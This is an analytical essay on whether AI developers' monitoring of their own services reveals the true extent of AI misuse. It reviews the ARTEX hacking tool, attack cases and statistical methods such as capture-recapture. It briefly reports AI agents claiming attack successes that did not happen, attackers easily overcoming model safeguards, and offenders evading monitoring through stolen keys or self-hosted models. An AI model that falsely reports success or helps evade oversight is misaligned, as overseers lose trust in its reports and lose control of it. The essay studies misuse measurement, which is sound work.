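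The FBI's finding is about the choice of model and doesn't establish where the model runs. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so an attacker could run one privately, but the alert describes ARTEX as connecting to "external LLM providers", and the low cost it mentions sounds like the price of a commercial service. If the attackers were paying DeepSeek, the company could still see their requests. The alert also uses its categories loosely. It lists Grok among "open-source or Chinese-origin models", although the American company xAI owns Grok and runs it on its own servers.

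Investigators could settle this by publishing where the requests went as well as the model's name. Software that calls a model needs an address for each request, so the address should often be in the same files.

In one campaign, the attackers used both American and Chinese models. CrowdStrike investigated attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which, according to the FBI, hackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that the attackers ran the hacking tool ARTEX mainly with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but also used Claude Code and Grok. CrowdStrike discovered the operation partly because the attackers had left prompts, session histories and settings in public folders. Anthropic and xAI could each have seen a small part of the campaign. If Anthropic had reported only its part, readers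 might have concluded that these hackers preferred Claude.

Amazon found another use of ARTEX, which supports the third view. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes Chinese-linked groups that used the program to steal keys to AI models on a large scale. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys. Amazon has a stake in this because it sells access to models to the kind of customer whose keys these groups steal.

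Logs from such software are better evidence of which model an attacker used than of what the attack achieved. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* cites a Check Point study that found AI agents running large attacks for a few hundred dollars, but also failing and reporting successes that had not happened.

### What the British government reported

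The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations respond to attacks, reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, most prominently with ARTEX. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC as explaining that attackers combine such programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

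This phrase covers two of the three views, since it includes both open-weight models and resellers. The NCSC does not say in that passage how many attackers use each, and "open models" could again mean DeepSeek's own service. The passage also doesn't mention people who pay for a ChatGPT or Claude account, but it was explaining why attacks had become cheap, so the omission is weak evidence of how common those users are.

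The NCSC has little to gain from exaggerating, compared with a security company. It does want organisations to follow its advice on basic security, and the finding suits that purpose because the attacks exploited only known weaknesses. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect, and an agency that learns of attacks from the victims will hear more about this kind than about intrusions nobody has noticed.

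The British and American accounts suggest that the view that capable offenders leave first is at least partly wrong. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex operations, so its users need not be careful experts. At a conference in November, CrowdStrike's Eric Loui described hackers who gave a model very basic instructions and let the surrounding software do the rest. Johnson reports that in an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the AI agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. Loui said that older open models such as DeepSeek's worked well enough for many of these groups and that their safeguards were easy to overcome. Price and convenience once kept beginners on mainstream services but may now be drawing some of them away.

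### What a count of exposed machines can show

Companies that scan the internet can count machines running AI software without knowing who uses them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in early November Censys found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the public. About 650 were in two groups of identically configured machines, so the number of separate operators is probably much lower. Only 155 also ran other software that Censys classes as a threat. Some of the exposed systems may belong to authorised testers, according to UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online*. In a wider count, the company Infrawatch found 8,105 machines running programs of this type, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

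Censys also counts exposed AI software in general. Its count rose from 164,088 internet addresses in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). The count covers 44 products, and 113,926 of the machines run n8n, which people use to connect AI agents to other services. The total therefore doesn't measure how many servers run open-weight models.

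Even a perfect count of exposed servers would be better evidence of what thieves could hijack than of misuse, since most of the servers presumably belong to honest people who configured them badly. The count also misses offenders who keep a model on a laptop or a properly protected server. It could therefore be far higher or far lower than the number of offenders with private models.

In one 30-day period, ThreatDown, which sells security services, counted over 22 million downloads of models that their makers advertise as uncensored. Hardly any of these models appear in the attacks that outsiders have examined. Either nearly all the downloads are harmless, automated or abandoned, or investigators seldom find the people who misuse the models.

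### Six cases

The table leaves out attacks that are known only from developers' own reports.

| Case and source | Date | Model | Channel | Could the developer have seen it? | Did it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoidLink (Check Point Research) | Made public January 2026 | Not named | ByteDance's paid coding tool | ByteDance presumably could | Unknown |
| Mexican water utility (ThreatDown, citing Dragos) | Early 2026 | Commercial models, not named | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |
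| Break-ins at 14 or more companies (OALABS Research) | Published June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, some GPT-5.2-Codex | Stolen Claude installation; owner of the Codex account unknown | Yes, with Claude under a programmer's name | Ten automatic warnings; anything further unknown |
| Telegram apps (Cisco Talos) | Published August 2026 | Not named; the second was uncensored | Unknown | Probably for the first model; for the second, it depends on where it ran | The first model refused; anything further unknown |
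| South Korean finance (TechRadar, citing CrowdStrike) | Published October 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also Claude Code and Grok | DeepSeek's service or a private copy; accounts for the others unknown | Anthropic and xAI in part; DeepSeek if the attackers used its service | Unknown |
| Theft of AI keys (Greig, citing Amazon) | Published November 2026 | Not named | Stolen keys | Yes, under the victims' names | Unknown |

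Six cases are too few for percentages, and the models are identified in only two of them. At least four cases involved commercial services, and two involved stolen access. It is not certain in any of the six that the attacker ran a model privately. The closest case is that of the espionage group UNC6508, which Google suspects of running an open-weight model inside its victims' cloud systems.

The cases are also a biased sample. At least four of the six came to light wholly or partly because the attackers exposed their own files. People who are careless with their files probably also care less about who reads their prompts, so they have less reason to avoid a monitored service. People who take the trouble to run a private model are likely to protect their logs too.

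Differences in logging add to the bias. Commercial coding agents store detailed logs where investigators know to look, while someone using a private model may keep no log. If investigators were five times as likely to find files from commercial tools, they would see five commercial cases for every private one even if attackers used both equally.

Investigators can seldom tell from a victim's systems which model an attacker used. Those systems may record the attacker's commands and the files he copied, but the model normally runs elsewhere, on a developer's servers or the attacker's computer. If the model is commercial, its developer may also have a record of the attack. UNC6508 was unusual because it put its model on computers that somebody else would eventually investigate.

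## How far monitored traffic misstates real misuse

Nobody has a full record of AI misuse to check developers' figures against. But arithmetic can show how wrong those figures would be if a given amount and kind of misuse were hidden, and which errors a developer could fix by monitoring its own services better.

A developer can misjudge the amount of misuse, its mix (such as how much of it is severe) or its trend, and can get one of these wrong without the others. For example, a developer that catches one offender in a hundred every year badly underestimates the amount but gets the trend right.

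### Coverage in an invented year

For each channel c, let M_c be the number of incidents of misuse, d_c the chance that a developer detects an incident and attributes it to the right actor, and s_c the share of incidents that are severe. Coverage is the share of all misuse that developers detect and attribute correctly:

Coverage = Σ d_c M_c / Σ M_c

The symbol Σ means adding up over all channels. Coverage is therefore the average chance of detection, with busier channels counting for more.

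Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen in a year. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Channel | Incidents | Chance of detection | Severe share | Detected | Severe and detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored accounts | 700 | 0.5 | 5% | 350 | 17.5 |
| Resold or stolen access | 100 | 0.2 | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Self-hosted models | 200 | 0 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| All channels | 1,000 | 0.37 | 8.5% | 370 | 21.5 |

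Developers detect 370 of the 1,000 incidents, so coverage is 37%. The 0.2 for resold or stolen access could mean that they notice 60% of those incidents but identify the right person in only a third of the ones they notice.

A developer that knew its coverage could correct the total by dividing 370 by 0.37. In practice it has to guess its coverage, and research on other cybercrime shows that such a guess can be far off. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) estimated how much victims paid the operators of the DeadBolt ransomware. A method that may have captured every payment gave $2.47 million, 39 times the estimate based on data from two popular internet-scanning services. The scanning data therefore covered less than 3% of the revenue.

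Coverage also depends on what counts as one incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed AI agent failures, gives a malware campaign a single record however many victims it had, and warns that its counts do not estimate prevalence. A developer's coverage would likewise differ depending on whether it counted requests, accounts, people or campaigns.

### Where the error in the severe share comes from

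The true severe share is the average of s_c over all incidents, or mean(s). The developer can only calculate the share among the incidents it detected:

Observed severe share = Σ d_c s_c M_c / Σ d_c M_c

Dividing the top and bottom by the total number of incidents turns this into mean(d × s) / mean(d). Subtracting the true share gives the error:

Error = [mean(d × s) − mean(d) × mean(s)] / mean(d)

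The part in square brackets is the covariance of d and s across channels, weighted by M_c. It is positive if the better-watched channels have more of the severe misuse and negative if they have less. So:

Error = Cov(d, s) / mean(d)

In the example, mean(d × s) is 0.0215 and mean(d) × mean(s) is 0.37 × 0.085, or 0.03145, so the covariance is −0.00995. Dividing it by 0.37 gives an error of −2.7 percentage points, which makes the severe share appear to be 5.8% instead of the true 8.5%.

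Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives the same formula for online surveys in which people choose whether to take part. A person's chance of responding replaces the chance of detection, and their answer replaces severity.

This error arises because developers detect misuse better on some channels than on others, not from weak detection alone. If the detection rate halved on every channel, developers would find 185 incidents instead of 370, but the severe share would still appear to be 5.8%.

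The formula assumes that, within a channel, developers are as likely to detect a severe incident as a minor one. That is probably false, and either kind could be easier to detect. Suppose that investigators look harder for severe cases and catch 80% of those on monitored accounts, while the total they detect there stays at 350. They would then have 32 severe cases among 370, or 8.6%, which is close to the true share only because two errors cancel. If serious offenders on monitored accounts instead hid well enough that investigators caught only 20% of their incidents, the severe share would appear to be 3.0%.

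### What better monitoring can't fix

If developers caught all 800 incidents on monitored accounts and on resold or stolen access, they would find that 55 were severe, or 6.9%, which is still 1.6 points too low. Perfect monitoring of the channels that developers can reach would remove only about 40% of the original error.

Bethlehem has a separate formula for the error from leaving out people who can never take part in a survey, such as those without internet access in an online one. It multiplies the share of people left out by the difference between those included and those left out. Here that is 0.2 × (6.9% − 15%), or −1.6 points. Bethlehem adds that this error may not disappear as more people get internet access, because the few who remain offline may differ more and more from everyone else. The same could happen if most casual users of self-hosted models went back to commercial ones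 and only the most secretive offenders kept self-hosting.

Collecting more records from the same channels doesn't help either. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, uses a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that explains why:

Error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the data include, σ measures how much members of the population vary, and ρ is the correlation between being in the data and having the characteristic of interest. The number of records affects the error only through f, so the error would stay the same if misuse and detections both grew tenfold.

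In the invented example, ρ is about −0.07. This very weak tendency for severe cases to escape detection makes the severe share look about a third smaller than it is. If every channel had a thousand times as many incidents, developers would have 370,000 records and still make the same error. A random sample of about 108 incidents from all channels would typically estimate the severe share just as accurately.

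Even a large survey can be inaccurate if some groups are less likely to respond. Chooi examined a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election, in which Trump voters were slightly less likely to take part. The correlation between voting for Trump and taking part averaged only −0.0044 across states, yet the estimate of Trump's vote from the 4,222 respondents in Texas was no more accurate than one expected from a random sample of 19 people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with about 25,000 respondents a week overestimated vaccination by 37% on average, while one with about 2,700 was off by 14%. Similarly, a developer that bans many users may still have an inaccurate picture of who misuses AI.

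### When developers exaggerate severity

Monitored traffic can also overstate the severe share. If the 1,000 incidents and the chances of detection stay the same, but the severe share is 10% on monitored accounts, 10% on resold or stolen access and 2% on self-hosted models, developers see a severe share of 10% when the true one is 8.4%.

It is equally plausible that developers' records make misuse look worse than it is. This would be the case if most people who misuse private models do so in fairly minor ways, and much of the demand for uncensored models seems to be for sexual role-play. The evidence on self-hosted models mostly covers how many exist and what people say about them, so it can't establish which of the two accounts is closer to the truth.

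People who read only the published threat reports may get a much more exaggerated picture than the developers have. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel in which someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it. The biases at each stage multiply. Suppose that 5 of every 100 incidents are severe, and that a severe incident is twice as likely as a minor one to get through each of three stages (detection, full investigation and publication). Severe incidents are then eight times as likely to be published, and make up about 30% of published cases.

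### How a rise can look like a fall

In the second year of the invented example, 600 incidents happen on monitored accounts, 300 through resold or stolen access, and 600 on self-hosted models. Each channel has the same chance of detection and the same share of severe incidents as in the first version.

| | First year | Second year | First year, if hidden misuse is milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
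| Detected incidents | 370 | 360 | 370 |
| Coverage | 37% | 24% | 37% |
| True severe share | 8.5% | 12% | 8.4% |
| Severe share among detected incidents | 5.8% | 7.5% | 10% |

Misuse has risen by half, but detections have fallen from 370 to 360, so a developer could honestly report a slight fall in misuse. Severe incidents have more than doubled, from 85 to 180, while the number that developers detect has risen only from about 21 to 27.

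The number of detections is coverage multiplied by misuse. Here misuse grew by a factor of 1.5 while coverage fell to 0.65 of its earlier level, so detections were 0.97 of their earlier number. Detections are a reliable measure of changes in misuse only if coverage stays the same, but coverage falls whenever people move to less visible channels. In the model of channel choice, they may move because monitoring has improved.

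The developers in this example could have noticed part of the change. Their detections on monitored accounts fell from 350 to 300, but those involving resold or stolen access tripled from 20 to 60. Publishing the figures by channel would have revealed this increase, which the small fall in the total concealed, but not the growth on self-hosted models.

The chance of detecting misuse also changes within a channel. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses Anthropic's ban totals in an index of AI incidents, warns that companies find more violations when they invest more in detection, and that their criteria may change over time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) argues that the number of reported incidents combines how often AI causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. If twice as many people use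 a chatbot and the same share of them misuse it, misuse doubles.

These explanations have a limit, because a developer can't catch more than 100% of misuse. Suppose a developer's detections rise eightfold, as Anthropic's bans roughly did in early 2026. Better detection could explain the whole rise only if the developer had previously been catching at most an eighth of the misuse. If it had been catching more, misuse must have grown. This reasoning requires a consistent count of genuine cases, which Anthropic's ban totals don't provide.

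### Worst-case bounds

A developer that knows how much misuse it can't see can calculate a range for the share of all misuse that is severe, without assuming anything about what the unseen misuse is like. Manski (2026) explains this method, which economists use when some data are missing, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*.

Suppose that 30% of misuse is unseen and that 5% of the seen misuse is severe. If none of the unseen misuse is severe, the severe share of all misuse is 0.7 × 5%, or 3.5%. If all of it is severe, the share is 3.5% + 30%, or 33.5%. The true share must lie between these limits, and the gap between them always equals the unseen share, however many incidents the developer records. In the first year of the invented example, with 63% of misuse undetected, the limits would be about 2% and 65%.

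Researchers often avoid such wide ranges by assuming that the missing cases resemble the ones they have, which here gives a single figure of 5%. Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible when researchers only observe what people do. For AI misuse, it would mean that people who run private models are as dangerous as people who use ChatGPT, which is the point in dispute.

A weaker assumption can still narrow the range. If unseen misuse is between half and three times as likely to be severe as seen misuse, the true share lies between 4.3% and 8%. But someone who believes that the most capable offenders leave first has no reason to accept the upper limit of three times. Stronger assumptions give more precise answers that fewer people have reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

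*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests applying Manski's bounds to databases of AI incidents, which tend to record the most visible events. As with misuse, the analyst first has to know what fraction of incidents is missing. Without that figure, the upper bound on the share of incidents that are severe could be close to 100%.

### Estimating the unseen from two ban lists

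Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish. They catch some, tag them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have tags. If a quarter of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. This is capture-recapture. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes its simplest version, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator:

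Estimated total = n1 × n2 / n12

Here n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, and n12 is the number caught both times.

Two developers could do the same with lists of people they have banned. Suppose one has banned 100 offenders and the other 80, and 20 people are on both lists. The estimated total is 100 × 80 / 20, or 400. The lists contain 160 different people, so about 240 offenders are on neither.

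This works only if being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. But developers tip each other off. Suppose the first developer tells the second about 20 more of its offenders, and the second finds and bans them. The second list grows to 100 people and the overlap to 40, so the estimate drops to 100 × 100 / 40, or 250, even though the number of offenders hasn't changed. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such people "precaptured" and compare the problem to setting aside some fish from the first net and counting them again in the second catch.

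AI developers now exchange tips routinely enough to make their ban lists less useful for estimating what the lists miss, though the exchange may be good for safety. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, which can include suspected offenders and how to recognise them. The Forum had already notified researchers at other member firms about OpenAI's threat reports. By February 2026, it intended to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership, according to its *Progress Update*. Developers could reduce the problem by recording how they first found each offender and leaving those found through a tip out of the estimate.

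A list of misuse compiled by an outside organisation may not be independent of AI developers either. In its 2025 annual report on data breaches, for example, the telecoms company Verizon cites evidence of attackers using AI "as reported by the AI platforms themselves", according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*.

Even with independent lists, capture-recapture can't count offenders who have only used self-hosted models, because they have no chance of being on any developer's list. If there were 200 such people in addition to the 400 offenders in the example, the estimate would still be 400. The method can estimate how many offenders developers have missed on commercial services, but not how many have avoided those services.

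### When the estimate is too high

A ban can also make someone less likely to appear on a second list. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* discusses the possibility that some people are "trap-shy" and avoid a second survey after taking part in a first. This reduces the overlap between the two lists and so inflates the estimate. An offender who loses a ChatGPT account and then avoids Claude and Gemini would have the same effect, even if he gave up AI entirely.

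False names are probably a bigger problem. If the two developers recognise only 10 of the 20 people they have in common, the estimate doubles from 400 to 800. Comparing technical traces instead of names could inflate the estimate even more. *A different cup of TI?* compared the traces that two leading security vendors had published for 22 groups of attackers both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the traces matched. Anyone who counted each trace as a separate offender would greatly overestimate how many attackers remained undiscovered.

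A small overlap may also mean only that two organisations look in different places. In *The CTI Echo Chamber*, Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,308 public threat reports from two decades and found little overlap between vendors and strong biases towards particular regions and industries. If one company mostly investigates attacks in Europe and another mostly in Asia, their lists of attackers may barely overlap even if each has found nearly every attacker in its region.

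Some offenders are more careful than others, which pushes the estimate back down. Suppose 200 careless offenders each have a 40% chance of being on each list, and 200 careful ones have a 10% chance. Each list will contain about 100 people, with about 34 on both, and the estimate will be about 294 instead of the true 400. The careless offenders make up most of the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

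Because these errors work in opposite directions, it isn't safe to treat the result as either a minimum or a maximum.

### What happened with other hidden populations

Researchers have used capture-recapture to estimate the size of many groups with reasons to hide, including drug users and cannabis growers. With three or more lists, researchers can allow for some of the links between the lists, but the estimate may depend heavily on which links they include.

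Jones and colleagues showed how much estimates of a hidden population can depend on the statistical model, using data on heroin and crack cocaine users in England in 2009–10. Records of drug treatment, arrests and probation contained 192,551 different people. Four models reproduced the overlaps between these lists perfectly, but their estimates of the total number of users were 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have led to the highest estimate, which experts considered infeasible.

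All four models could fit perfectly because three lists produce only seven numbers: how many people are on each list alone, on each pair of lists, and on all three. A model with seven adjustable quantities can always match those numbers. But the researchers want to know how many people are on no list, and they can't determine from the data which model gets that right. AI companies' lists would have the same weakness, in addition to the problem of false names.

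The UK government published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery as part of the strategy behind a 2015 law. Silverman, who had produced the estimate from six lists, later found in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that other ways of choosing a model might have selected one of them.

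Evidence from outside the lists can help a great deal. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* (Jones, Welton and colleagues, 2015) estimated how many people injected drugs in Bristol, England. Models that fitted equally well gave estimates from 2,740 to 6,890. The researchers then removed long-term patients and people whom one service had referred to another, and took unstable housing into account. They also used a separate estimate based on the number of drug-related deaths in the city and the death rate among people who inject drugs. Their final estimate was 2,770.

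To do the same for AI misuse, researchers would need a count of some harm from a source other than developers, and a figure for how much of it a typical offender causes. For example, they could estimate the number of offenders by dividing the number of AI-written scam websites that appeared in a year by the number the average offender built. The estimate would include people who use self-hosted models, but only if investigators could recognise the websites, and often they couldn't. UK AISI notes that fraudsters usually hide what they do and that reports of AI-assisted crime don't always name the model.

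Estimates of hidden AI misuse are scarce. According to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remained limited for the vast majority of risks. A large 293-day scan for self-hosted models by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found many exposed machines running models with few or no safeguards, according to Dawan Africa's *Researchers flag 75% of open-source AI systems for potential criminal use* (2026). Like other such scans, it did not count misuse.

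### What developers can still conclude

A developer that detects very little misuse can still show that a kind of misuse occurs. Anthropic needed only one well-documented case to show that hackers use stolen customer keys to hide their requests among the customers' own. That case would be just as convincing whether Anthropic had caught one such hacker in ten or one in a thousand. Counts of confirmed cases are also reliable minimums, provided the developer hasn't counted one person several times or believed an offender's boasts.

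It is much harder to show that a kind of misuse is rare than to show that it happens. Suppose a developer has a 24% chance of detecting each incident and finds none all year. Eleven incidents would have produced at least one detection 95% of the time, so there were probably fewer than that. If the chance is only 2%, finding none is consistent with nearly 150 incidents. On a channel where the chance is zero, it is consistent with any number. Even these limits assume that each incident is detected or missed independently, but one careful offender may evade detection every time.

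Comparing two kinds of misuse requires a similar assumption, that the developer recognises both equally well. If a developer bans more people for malware than for phishing, as Anthropic probably did among the 832 accounts it analysed, malware may be more common or just easier to recognise.

Of the claims a developer might make from monitored traffic, the least secure is that misuse is falling, because the developer can't tell offenders who stop from those who move elsewhere. To support this claim, the developer would need evidence that the share of misuse it sees has not dropped, such as a matching fall in the harm victims report or in the number of AI-assisted attacks outside investigators find.
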